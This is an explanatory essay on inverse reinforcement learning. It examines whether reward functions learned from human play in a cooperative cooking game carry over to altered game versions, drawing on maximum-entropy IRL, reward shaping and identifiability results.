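# Testing whether a reward learned from players' behaviour carries over to new versions of a cooperative game

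## Learning a reward from play, and why to test it in a new game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. An IRL method starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of somebody acting, and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Somebody trying to collect as much of this reward as possible should act roughly as the recordings show. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three early algorithms and suggested that a machine could use them to learn a skill from an expert's example, or a scientist could use them to work out what a natural system is optimising.

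Computer games suit the second use well because they record every move and an experimenter can rebuild them at will. This allows a transfer test, in which researchers learn a reward from people playing one version of a game (the training game), hold the reward fixed, and examine the decisions it yields in versions nobody demonstrated (the variants). The test is meant to show whether the reward captures something the players value or only their habits in the training game.

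### A kitchen as a decision process

IRL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. Suppose a cook is alone in a small kitchen, making onion soup. The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next: where the cook stands, what she holds, how many onions are in the pot, and how long the soup has been cooking. At each timestep she picks an action, such as stepping left or putting down an onion. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the kitchen moves from state s to state s′ when she takes action a. Walls are part of the transition function because their only effect is to stop certain steps from moving her. The reward r(s, a) assigns a number to events, such as 20 for each soup served. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t timesteps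 away is multiplied by γᵗ. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, how the cook got there has no bearing on what happens next.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. It gives either a single action or a probability for each possible action. A policy's value is the average total discounted reward the agent gets by following it, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

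Adding a second cook requires only a small extension to the MDP. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a multi-agent MDP, in which each player has a set of actions and the next state depends on all the players' choices together, so the transition function is T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). To one cook, the other is part of the environment, and Carroll and colleagues use this to train an agent to work with people. They put a model of the human player inside the environment, treat its choices as part of the transitions, and solve the resulting one-player problem. A new partner can therefore change the transitions the agent faces as much as a new wall can.

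Their definition gives all players the same reward function, the points that the game awards. IRL tries to infer the player's own reward, which can differ from those points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such a case in *Overcooked*, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted for research. A player who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes, although making onion soup is the better strategy under the game's scoring. An artificial partner that ignored this preference added onions to the tomato soups, and the mixed soups scored no points.

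### From reward to behaviour, and back

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and computes a policy. Suppose the cook is holding a finished soup, and two passages lead round a counter to the serving hatch. She can serve the soup in four timesteps through the left passage or six through the right. With a reward of 20 and γ = 0.9, going left is worth 20 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 13.1 and going right is worth 20 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 10.6, so the best policy goes left. A full game has too many states to compare routes by hand, so a computer finds the best action in each state by trial and error, or by planning if it has the transition function.

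IRL runs in the opposite direction. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) describe the forward problem as finding a policy from the transitions and a reward, and the inverse problem as asking whether the reward can be recovered from the transitions and a policy. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject in The Gradient, describes how one of Ng and Russell's algorithms does this from recordings. The algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outscores every other policy on a list, computes the best policy for that reward, adds it to the list, and repeats. From many recordings of cooks who carry their soups round by the left, such a method may well infer a reward for serving soup. It may also infer a different reward because, as Ng and Russell stressed, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

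### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to learn from a demonstrator, so using IRL instead needs a justification. Behaviour cloning copies the player's actions without needing a reward or a transition function. It treats every recorded moment as a labelled example, with the state as input and the player's action as the label, and trains a classifier. Carroll and colleagues built models of human players this way. They described each state by 64 hand-chosen features, such as the player's distance from the nearest onion or pot, and trained a small neural network to output a probability for each possible action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) acknowledges that IRL often adds complexity by comparison, and suggests choosing between them by asking whether a reward or a policy describes the behaviour more compactly.

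The argument for learning a reward is that it should still apply when the surroundings change. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the kitchen with two passages, suppose a new counter blocks the left one. In every demonstration the cook turns left with her soup, so a cloned agent also turns left, walks into the counter and serves nothing. An agent with a reward for serving soup recalculates using the new transition function. Left is now worth nothing and right is still worth 10.6, so the agent goes right, although no cook in the recordings ever did. Calculating a new policy from an unchanged reward is called re-optimisation.

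Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran almost exactly this experiment in simulation. An agent had to reach a goal in a small maze where a wall forced it to go left during training and right during the test. For copying, they used an imitation method called GAIL, which, like behaviour cloning, produces a policy but no usable reward. The copied policy headed for the side that the wall now blocked. A policy trained in the new maze on a learned reward that depended only on the agent's state consistently reached the goal. In a harder task, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The copied policy scored −58.8 and did not move the ant forwards. A policy retrained on the learned reward made the ant crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3, well short of the 315.5 achieved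 by optimising the true reward directly.

The same experiments suggest that a reward learned by IRL does not always carry over to a changed environment. Fu and colleagues also learned rewards that could depend on the action as well as the state. In the maze, these did no better than copying, because they encouraged the agent to take the old path into the new wall.

The argument for transfer requires that what the demonstrator cares about stays the same when the surroundings change, and that the method has found it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, treats the first condition as a hypothesis about particular parts of a reward. For example, a driver's concern for safety may carry over to a new road network, and the review recommends testing this across environments. On the second condition, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026)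 write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward "can, in principle, transfer", but that demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine it. The McGill slides list the transferability of rewards as a presupposition of the field. That seems the right word, because the assumption may be false in any given case and has to be checked.

### *Overcooked* as a research game

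Much of the work on cooperation between people and machines uses Carroll and colleagues' research version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together against the clock. Their version keeps only onions, dishes and soups. A player puts three onions in a pot, lets them cook for 20 timesteps, takes the soup out in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns every player 20 points. Players have six actions: moving in each of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. If both players try to enter the same square, neither moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024).

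The rules are simple, and the difficulty comes from the other player. Carroll and colleagues explain this by contrast with competitive games, where an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain when the opponent slips. In their small example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the players share their winnings, an agent that makes the same assumption does worse than it expects. It counts on its partner to choose the branch worth 8, but the partner chooses differently and both end up with 1. In the kitchen version, a human player stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The quickest plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human naturally reaches for a dish. An agent that expects perfect play also goes for the dishes, and the two get in each other's way.

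Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens to bring out different problems of this kind. One is so cramped that the players keep colliding. In another, neither player can serve a dish alone, and in a third, it is better to pass onions across a counter than to carry them round. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of artificial partner. In three of the kitchens, agents that had practised with a cloned model of human play scored higher than agents that had practised only with other agents. In the other two, they scored about as high as the best of those agents. The study is good evidence that a partner's behaviour matters in this game, but it did not test transfer, since the researchers trained a separate human model and a separate agent for each kitchen. Some of the cloned models had trouble even in the kitchen they were trained on, repeating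 one useless action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move.

The game still suits a transfer test for two reasons. An experimenter can move a pot, a counter or an onion store without changing the other rules, which changes the best way to play but not what counts as a soup. The recordings also show players helping each other, for example by leaving an onion where the other cook can reach it. Under the original scoring, such help is weak evidence of generosity, because both players collect the points and a purely selfish cook would help too. The altered kitchen in *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), the main published case of the test with human players, is therefore important because each cook has a separate score and loses time by giving away an onion.

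### The test in five steps

The transfer test turns the argument about the closed passage into a procedure.

1. Fit a reward function to demonstrations from the training game.
2. Freeze it. Nothing that happens later may alter the numbers that the reward gives to situations and actions.
3. Vary the game, by changing the layout, the rules or the other player, and use no demonstrations from the new versions in learning.
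4. Derive decisions in each variant from the frozen reward, normally by re-optimisation.
5. Compare those decisions with a standard: what the players would do there, or what some rival explanation of their behaviour predicts.

A learned reward can reproduce good play in the training game and still be wrong, so good play there is weak evidence that the reward is right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows why. It assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, which in the kitchen might be soups served and steps walked. Its algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Holding back some recordings for checking, as Carroll and colleagues did with 15 per cent of theirs, doesn't solve this problem, because those games come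 from the same kitchen and a policy that only copies the players can do well on them.

The extreme case is a reward that gives 1 for whatever action the players usually took in a given state and 0 for anything else. An agent maximising it plays the training game just as the players did, but the reward is only their policy in another notation. If a counter is then put across the left passage, this reward still favours the step to the left, much as the action-dependent rewards did in the maze of Fu and colleagues. A reward for serving soup, or for the other cook having an onion, leads to different movements in the new kitchen but the same kind of outcome. Steps three and four are designed to distinguish these two possibilities, and a pass is meant to support the claim that the method learned a value rather than a policy.

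The fifth step is harder with people than with simulated agents. Fu and colleagues wrote the true reward themselves, hid it from the learning algorithm, and could score every transferred policy against it. Researchers don't know a human player's true reward, so they need a substitute, and the obvious one is how the same people play the variant.

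## Fitting a reward to recorded play

Oliveira and colleagues learned their rewards from 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino players to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, meaning more inclined to put the group's welfare ahead of personal achievement. If the two groups behaved differently, the researchers could check whether the rewards learned from them differed in the same way.

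### The unequal kitchen

The kitchen has two sides, and each chef must stay on one of them. A chef earns 10 points for every soup delivered, a round lasts 60 seconds, and both scores stay on the screen. The onion store is close to the stove on the left side and a long walk from it on the right. The sides are joined by a single square, which the researchers call the "cooperation bridge". The chef on the left can give up some of her cooking time to leave an onion there for the chef on the right.

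All 300 participants played the left side in Round 1. They did not know that the chef on the right was a computer program. It called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed, and an exclamation mark appeared on the bridge. Two more rounds tested whether receiving help made people more generous, but the rewards were fitted only to play from Round 1. The researchers paid participants $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they delivered.

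Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (analysis of variance, F = 11.81, P < 0.001), but the groups overlap a great deal. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players. These are larger than the averages, which suggests that many people shared little or nothing and a few shared a lot. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variance in sharing. The F statistic implies that group membership alone explains about 4 per cent.

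The groups also differed in gender. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino players and 22 per cent of the White players. Oliveira and colleagues report in an appendix that men shared about 10 per cent more than women, an effect twice as large as that of cultural group. They found that the difference between the groups remained significant after controlling for gender, age and politics, but the traces used for IRL carry only a group label, with no such control. If the two effects are on the same scale, a rough calculation suggests that the extra men account for between a third and a half of the raw gap. A reward learned from the Latino players therefore partly reflects the higher proportion of men among them.

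Players who shared lost points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that they recorded only what people did, not what they believed about the other chef. Someone who puts an onion on the bridge out of generosity looks the same in the recordings as someone who just wants the exclamation marks to stop.

### Cutting the games into traces

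The researchers cut each game into short traces to use as demonstrations. Each trace starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it down. They labelled a trace altruistic if the player put the onion on the bridge and non-altruistic if the player put it in their own pot, and they deleted every moment at which the player stood still. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16 per cent) were altruistic.

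They then sorted the traces into four datasets: altruistic, non-altruistic, Latino players' and White players'. Each trace appears in two datasets, one for its type and one for its player's group. The altruistic and non-altruistic sets provide reference points because they yield rewards for an imaginary chef who always shares and another who never does.

Oliveira and colleagues assumed that what players do after picking up an onion best shows how the groups differ. That is reasonable, since everybody fetches bowls in much the same way. But the traces contain no bowls or deliveries, and only delivering soup earns points. A reward fitted to them can give credit for putting an onion in the pot but not for delivering a soup. Potting onions and delivering soup go together in the training game, but they would not in a variant with the delivery area far from the stove.

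Cutting the games this way also hides much of the benefit of sharing. A trace ends when the player puts the onion on the bridge, before the other chef picks it up. The other chef appears holding an onion only in later traces, and by then it may be carrying one that it fetched itself. Deleting the pauses removes another clue, because a player who hesitates at the bridge may see little difference between the options. Fast players produce more traces, so each dataset gives them more weight.

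The counts also seem inconsistent with the Round 1 averages. Three onions make a soup, so 476 shared onions against 2,482 potted ones is about 0.58 per soup, more than twice the Latino average of 0.24. The way the researchers treated players who delivered no soup might explain part of this difference, but they do not discuss it. The averages are safer to use for comparing the groups than for estimating the rate of sharing.

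### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many rewards can explain the same recordings, so a fitting method needs a rule for choosing among them. Oliveira and colleagues used a rule from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to learn how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. Ziebart's team pointed out that even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with the drivers' choices, because it makes every route equally good. Abbeel and Ng's earlier method looked for an agent whose average features, such as the miles driven on motorways or the number of left turns, match the demonstrator's, but many different mixtures of routes can produce the same averages.

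Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the method as an option when no single reward is clearly better than the alternatives.

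The result is a simple formula for the probability of a path ζ:

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

Here R(ζ) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a chef holding an onion had only two possible paths, one to her pot and one to the bridge. Players in the study went to the pot 2,482 times and to the bridge 476 times. In the rewards that best fit these counts, the pot's reward would be higher by ln(2,482/476) ≈ 1.65. The gap would be smaller for a group that shared more often. In effect, the method estimates how much people care about sharing from how often they share.

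The formula allows for imperfect play because it gives worse paths a lower probability, but not zero. A fuller version replaces exp(R) with exp(βR), where β, the player's choice sharpness, is how reliably the player picks the option with the higher reward. Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1, so a group that chooses more randomly ends up with smaller differences in fitted reward, whatever its members value.

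Their reward was a weighted sum of features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network, which lets features interact. For example, holding an onion can then be worth more near the bridge than elsewhere.

### The algorithm, line by line

Oliveira and colleagues ran this version of the method separately on each of the four datasets. It works as a loop.

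1. Start with a neural network that has arbitrary weights. It takes 18 numbers describing the state of the game, passes them through a hidden layer of 200 units, and outputs a single number, the reward for being in that state.
2. Treat the current network as the reward and train an agent to collect as much of it as possible. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in small steps. They tuned its settings with Population Based Training, which runs many training runs side by side and builds on the best.
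3. Use the resulting policy to work out how often the agent visits each state s. This is the expected visit count, E[μ(s)].
4. Subtract it from the visit count in the human traces, μ_D(s). The difference, μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)], is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the reward of each state.
5. Pass this difference back through the network and adjust its weights, so that the reward rises in states that people visited more than the agent did and falls in states that they visited less. Then return to step 2 with the new reward.

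The subtraction in step 4 follows from the formula for P(ζ). The logarithm of a recorded path's probability is R(ζ) − log Z. If the reward of state s goes up slightly, R(ζ) rises in proportion to the number of times the recorded path visits s, and log Z rises in proportion to the number of visits the model expects. Raising the reward therefore makes the recordings more probable when the recorded visits outnumber the expected ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed that training a network only requires multiplying the difference between recorded and expected visits by the effect of each weight on the reward, which ordinary neural network software calculates.

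Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of every 100 traces in a dataset end at the bridge and 80 at the pot, while the current agent goes to the bridge 5 times out of 100 and to the pot 95 times. The difference at the bridge is 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15, so the reward there rises. The difference at the pot is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so the reward there falls. The next agent goes to the bridge more often, and the process repeats until the agent's counts roughly match those in the dataset.

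Step 2 used PPO, whereas Wulfmeier and colleagues knew the transition function and calculated the policy from it. Their calculation gives each action a probability that depends on the exponential of the reward it leads to, as the theory requires. PPO does not need a transition function, which is convenient in a game with a second chef. But it searches for the policy with the most reward, and a policy that always takes the better path cannot go to the bridge 16 per cent of the time. How well the visit counts match therefore depends partly on how much randomness PPO leaves in the policy, which is unrelated to what the players value.

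### The eighteen numbers

The reward can depend only on what its inputs describe. Oliveira and colleagues chose the nine features that make up the 18 numbers partly by judgement and partly by looking at training results.

| Feature | Numbers | Meaning in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Chef's position relative to the onion store | 2 | Still defined, but fitted to the original distances |
| Chef's position relative to the bridge | 2 | Still defined, but fitted to the original distances |
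| Chef's position relative to the stove | 2 | Still defined, but fitted to the original distances |
| Direction the chef is facing | 4 | Still defined, but the useful direction may change |
| Chef's place on the shortest path to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 | Tied to the original layout |
| Onion on the bridge | 1 | Unchanged |
| Onions in the chef's pot | 1 | Unchanged |
| Chef has an onion | 1 | Unchanged |
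| Other chef has an onion | 1 | Unchanged |

Fourteen of the 18 numbers describe where the chef is or which way she is facing, and only four describe who has an onion or where one is. The numbers for the shortest path are the most worrying for a transfer test because they mark four particular squares between the onion store and the stove. In a new kitchen, the path might have six squares or run somewhere else. Redefining these numbers would change the reward that was supposed to stay fixed, but leaving them alone may reward the chef for walking where the path used to be. The list also has no equivalent numbers for the path to the bridge, so the reward can capture more about cooking habits than sharing habits.

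The reward depends on the state and not on the action. Rewards of this kind carried over to the new maze in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. But such a reward can still encode a habit of movement here, because a state that includes the chef's direction and her place on a route contains much information about her next step.

No feature records the other chef's call for help, the time left or either score, all of which might matter to a player. The reward for a shared onion is therefore the same whether or not anyone has asked for it, although the people in the recordings could see the calls. The feature for onions in the pot records only whether there are any, so a pot with one onion earns the same reward as a pot with three.

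### What the rewards looked like, and how well they fitted

Oliveira and colleagues compared the rewards learned from Latino and White players on three features. Onions in the chef's own pot had a high value in both rewards. An onion on the bridge and the other chef having an onion both had a higher value in the Latino players' reward. On a scale where onions in the chef's own pot count as 1, the other chef having an onion had a value of 0.27 for the Latino players and 0.08 for the White players. It had a value of 1 in the reward learned only from altruistic traces and 0 in the one learned only from non-altruistic traces.

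It would be premature to treat 0.27 and 0.08 as altruism weights, meaning how much a player counts another's benefit relative to her own. The Latino figure is more than three times the White figure, although Latino players shared only 1.7 times as much per soup, and the method does not force these ratios to agree. In a network with a hidden layer, one feature's contribution also depends on the other features, and the researchers do not explain how they reduced it to one number. They give no margin of error, so it is unclear whether a second fit, from different starting weights or with different players, would produce similar figures.

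The researchers judged the fit by comparing the states the trained agent passed through with those in the human traces, using mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. They do not publish the result or compare it with a simpler model. An appendix shows an agent trained on Latino players' traces putting an onion on the bridge and an agent trained on White players' traces carrying one to its pot. These examples illustrate the difference but do not measure it, since people in both groups did both things. The University of Washington (2025) said in its announcement of the study that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions in the game. The article gives no count of onions given away and relies on a ratio calculated from the learned rewards.

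Ziebart and colleagues published a measure of fit that is a good model for this step. They fitted their reward to 20 per cent of the taxi trips and used it to predict the other 7,403. The predicted routes matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The difference shows how much the learned preferences add to an obvious rule. In the kitchen, the obvious rule is that the chef always cooks, which is right for 84 per cent of the traces. A learned reward ought to do better than this rule on players whose games were left out of the fitting.

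### Choices for anyone fitting a reward

The choice of features probably matters most for transfer. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that a learned reward can transfer between scenarios that share the same features, which is a reason to leave out features that make sense in only one layout. This may worsen the fit in the training game. A cautious tester could fit the reward with and without those features and check whether the difference between the groups remains.

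The choice of players needs as much care. *Data for IRL*, a post on an online forum, argues that researchers have widely neglected what data IRL needs to learn human values correctly. Oliveira and colleagues required participants to show that they could move, carry ingredients and deliver a soup before starting. They did not balance the groups by gender. A tester could do so by recruiting differently or by giving some traces more weight.

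Ziebart and colleagues show that the error in the demonstrated feature averages shrinks as the number of samples grows. The error rises only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding a few features raises it only slightly. But these bounds assume independent samples, and ten onions carried by one person are not independent. The network in the kitchen study also has about 4,000 weights, more than the number of traces in all the datasets, which makes it more important to check the results on unseen players.

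The remaining choice is whether to fit one reward per group or one per person. Each participant supplied about ten traces on average, of which one or two were altruistic, so a separate network for each person would mostly fit noise. A group reward draws on more data, but it describes an average player, and group membership explains about 4 per cent of the variance in this study. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites several methods between these two options, which infer more than one reward function from a mixed set of demonstrators. Such a method might find a few frequent sharers in both groups, with more of them among the Latino players. Recording longer rounds would help more than recruiting more people, because it would provide enough decisions from each person to fit a reward.

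## Why one game cannot settle which reward the players had

Even with unlimited recordings from one kitchen, many rewards would fit the players' behaviour, and two of those rewards can lead to opposite decisions in another kitchen.

### Three rewards that fit the same play

A toy model, invented here for illustration and not taken from any study, shows how bad this can get. A player holding an onion can cook it, which takes c steps and is worth 1 to her, or share it, which takes s steps and is worth w. A round is short, so she compares the options by their reward per step. Her choice sharpness, β, sets how reliably she picks the better one:

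ln(P(share) / P(cook)) = β(w/s − 1/c)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of sharing, which is zero when she shares half the time and negative when she shares less. Suppose both options take four steps, and she shares as often as the traces of Oliveira and colleagues suggest, 476 times in 2,958, or 16.1 per cent. The log-odds are then −1.65, so β(1 − w) must be about 6.6. This is one equation with two unknowns, and for every w below 1 some β solves it.

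| Value of sharing, w | Choice sharpness, β | Shares when s = 4 | Shares when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 9.05 | 16.1% | about 26% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 16.1% | nearly 100% |
| −1 | 3.3 | 16.1% | about 8% |

The first player is mildly generous. (The 0.27 is the value Oliveira and colleagues reported for the other chef having an onion in the Latino players' reward, and is used here only as a familiar number.) The second player values a shared onion almost as much as a cooked one and is very careful, so she usually takes the slightly better option. The third dislikes sharing and does it only because she makes many mistakes. All three share with the same probability, so no number of four-step games can tell them apart.

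The last column gives their choices after the experimenter moves the bridge so that sharing takes two steps. The careful player now shares almost every onion, since sharing has become the better option and she rarely errs. The player who dislikes sharing shares half as often as before, because the shorter route brings the unpleasant result sooner. A player with w = 0 would still share 16 per cent of the onions.

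Setting β to 1, as Ziebart and colleagues in effect did, changes the units but leaves the ambiguity. The first player's rewards become 9.05 for cooking and 2.44 for sharing, the second's 66.1 and 59.5, and the third's 3.3 and −3.3. The gap is 6.6 in each case, and the four-step games can determine only that gap. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention explicitly, measuring rewards in units of the demonstrators' randomness. A tester who set β to 1 and also fixed the reward for cooking at 1 would get w = −5.6, a strong dislike of sharing that comes entirely from the choice of units.

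### Potential shaping

The players in the toy model want different things. Rewards can also differ in when they pay out, and this is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attached an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and changed the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. The player gets an advance for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. This change is called potential shaping, and it never alters the best policy. To see why, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

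[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). In a game that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best one stays best. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number may make the best policy no longer best in some game, unless something more is known about the game.

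The proof never mentions the transition function, so shaping looks harmless for transfer. It is harmless as long as the reward really depends on the state that follows. But IRL methods often fit a reward to the state and the action alone, and then the shaped reward is an average over what usually follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The training game's transition function T is now inside the reward, and a tester who freezes r′ freezes the old kitchen along with it.

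Suppose the cook with a finished soup and two passages loses nothing by waiting and earns 20 for serving. Suppose also that the first square of the left passage has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, stepping left from the junction now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the next step earns 10 less, which is worth 9 less at the junction after discounting. The two cancel, so the cook's best route is still the left one, worth 13.1. If a counter then closes the left passage, the frozen reward still gives 9 for trying to step left, but the cook never reaches the square where she would lose it again. She can collect 9 at every timestep by walking into the counter, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Serving the soup by the right passage is worth only 10.6, so the re-optimised agent walks into the counter for ever. The action-dependent rewards in the maze of Fu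 and colleagues failed in much the same way.

In the training game, stepping left always led to the square, so a reward for stepping left and a reward for arriving at the square fit the recordings equally well. In the new kitchen, however, the reward for arriving at the square would have been zero.

### How much freedom is left

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how many rewards fit one player in one environment. They assumed a player who picks actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their long-run value:

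π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and carrying on in the same manner, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. (Cao and colleagues write λ for 1/β.) Because Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An observer can estimate π and T from enough play, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function V, the formula gives a reward under which the observed policy is exactly optimal. The formula's last two terms are potential shaping again, with Φ = −V.

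Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a small kitchen has 1,000 states and the usual six actions, so a reward consists of 6,000 numbers. The policy supplies five independent probabilities per state, since the six must add up to 1, which makes 5,000. One number per state remains free, even if the players' behaviour is known perfectly. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward (1/β) ln π(a | s), which restates the policy. Every reward in the family produces the same choices, so the one a fitting method returns depends on the method.

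Recordings of perfect players would rule out even fewer rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave different kinds of data the same. If players choose in the noisy way Cao and colleagues assumed, with a known β, unlimited recordings determine the reward except for shaping and one further kind of change, described below. If players always choose the best action, many more changes leave the recordings the same. In the toy model, a perfect player would never share in the four-step kitchen, so an observer would learn only that w is below 1. The rate of an imperfect player's lapses would also indicate how far below 1 it is.

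A change in the effects of actions matters when the reward may depend on the next state. An observer never sees a transition that the training game does not allow, and where an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over them affects behaviour. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any expected rewards we assign to the situations where an action has different effects in the new game, some reward function gives those values in the new game and still produces exactly the same behaviour in the old one. The recordings therefore put no limit on the expected reward in those situations in the new game. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from shaping remains.

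They also note that if players in the new game mostly reach states that never occurred in the old one, the learned reward in those states reflects the assumptions built into the learning method. This applies to the kitchen study even though its reward depends only on the state, because a neural network will output a number for a chef eleven squares from the stove whether or not any player ever stood there.

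### What a second kitchen adds

Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern in past decisions is a poor guide to what follows a reform. A forecast needs the preferences behind the decisions. To recover them, Cao and colleagues proposed watching players with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Either method can determine the reward except for a constant added everywhere, which changes no decision in a game of unlimited length.

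A shaping term that cancels in one kitchen may not cancel in another. In the kitchen with the closed passage, real cooks do not walk into the counter, so the reward that gave 9 for the step to the left no longer fits their behaviour.

In the toy model, if A is the log-odds of sharing in the four-step kitchen and B is the log-odds in the kitchen where sharing takes two steps, then β = 4(B − 2A) and w = (B − A)/(B − 2A). If the players share 26.1 per cent of their onions in the second kitchen, B is −1.04, so β = 9.05 and w = 0.27. This rules out the other two players in the table.

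*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for the general case that a computer can run. Both kitchens share one reward, so the formula of Cao and colleagues must give the same r(s, a) in each. Setting the two versions equal gives one linear equation for every pair of state and action. With n states, the unknowns are the n values of V in each kitchen, 2n in total. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which means that the equations determine every unknown except the constant. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check in that form, and they did not check it in their own experiments.

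Some variations on this theorem apply directly to a cooking game. Using one kitchen and two discount factors works only if the players' actions differ enough in their effects. It is also harder for an experimenter to change how much people care about later soups than to move a counter. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it easier to recover, especially when there are few features, provided that the true reward is such a sum.

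Rolland and colleagues also show that if the state includes something that runs on its own, whatever the players do, then no number of demonstrators or environments can identify the reward, even up to a constant. The weather, one of their examples, is such a thing, and so is the clock in a 60-second round. But a bonus that depends only on the clock is the same for every policy, so it changes no decisions unless a variant lets players gain extra time. Testers often don't need to recover the reward fully, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which a reward that fits two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even when the reward remains uncertain.

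Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply the same idea to games with several players in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, changing a player's partners instead of the kitchen.

### How different the kitchens must be

The rank test only gives a pass or a fail, and with a finite number of recordings a pass can mean very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example with two states, in which the demonstrator earns 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. In the first environment, her actions have no effect on where she goes next. In the second, one action in one state shifts the odds by a tiny amount, which is enough to pass the test. But she has so little control in either environment that her choices are close to random, and a reward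 with the sign flipped, −1 in the good state, explains them almost as well. In a third environment, where her actions do matter, an agent with the flipped reward tries to leave the good state.

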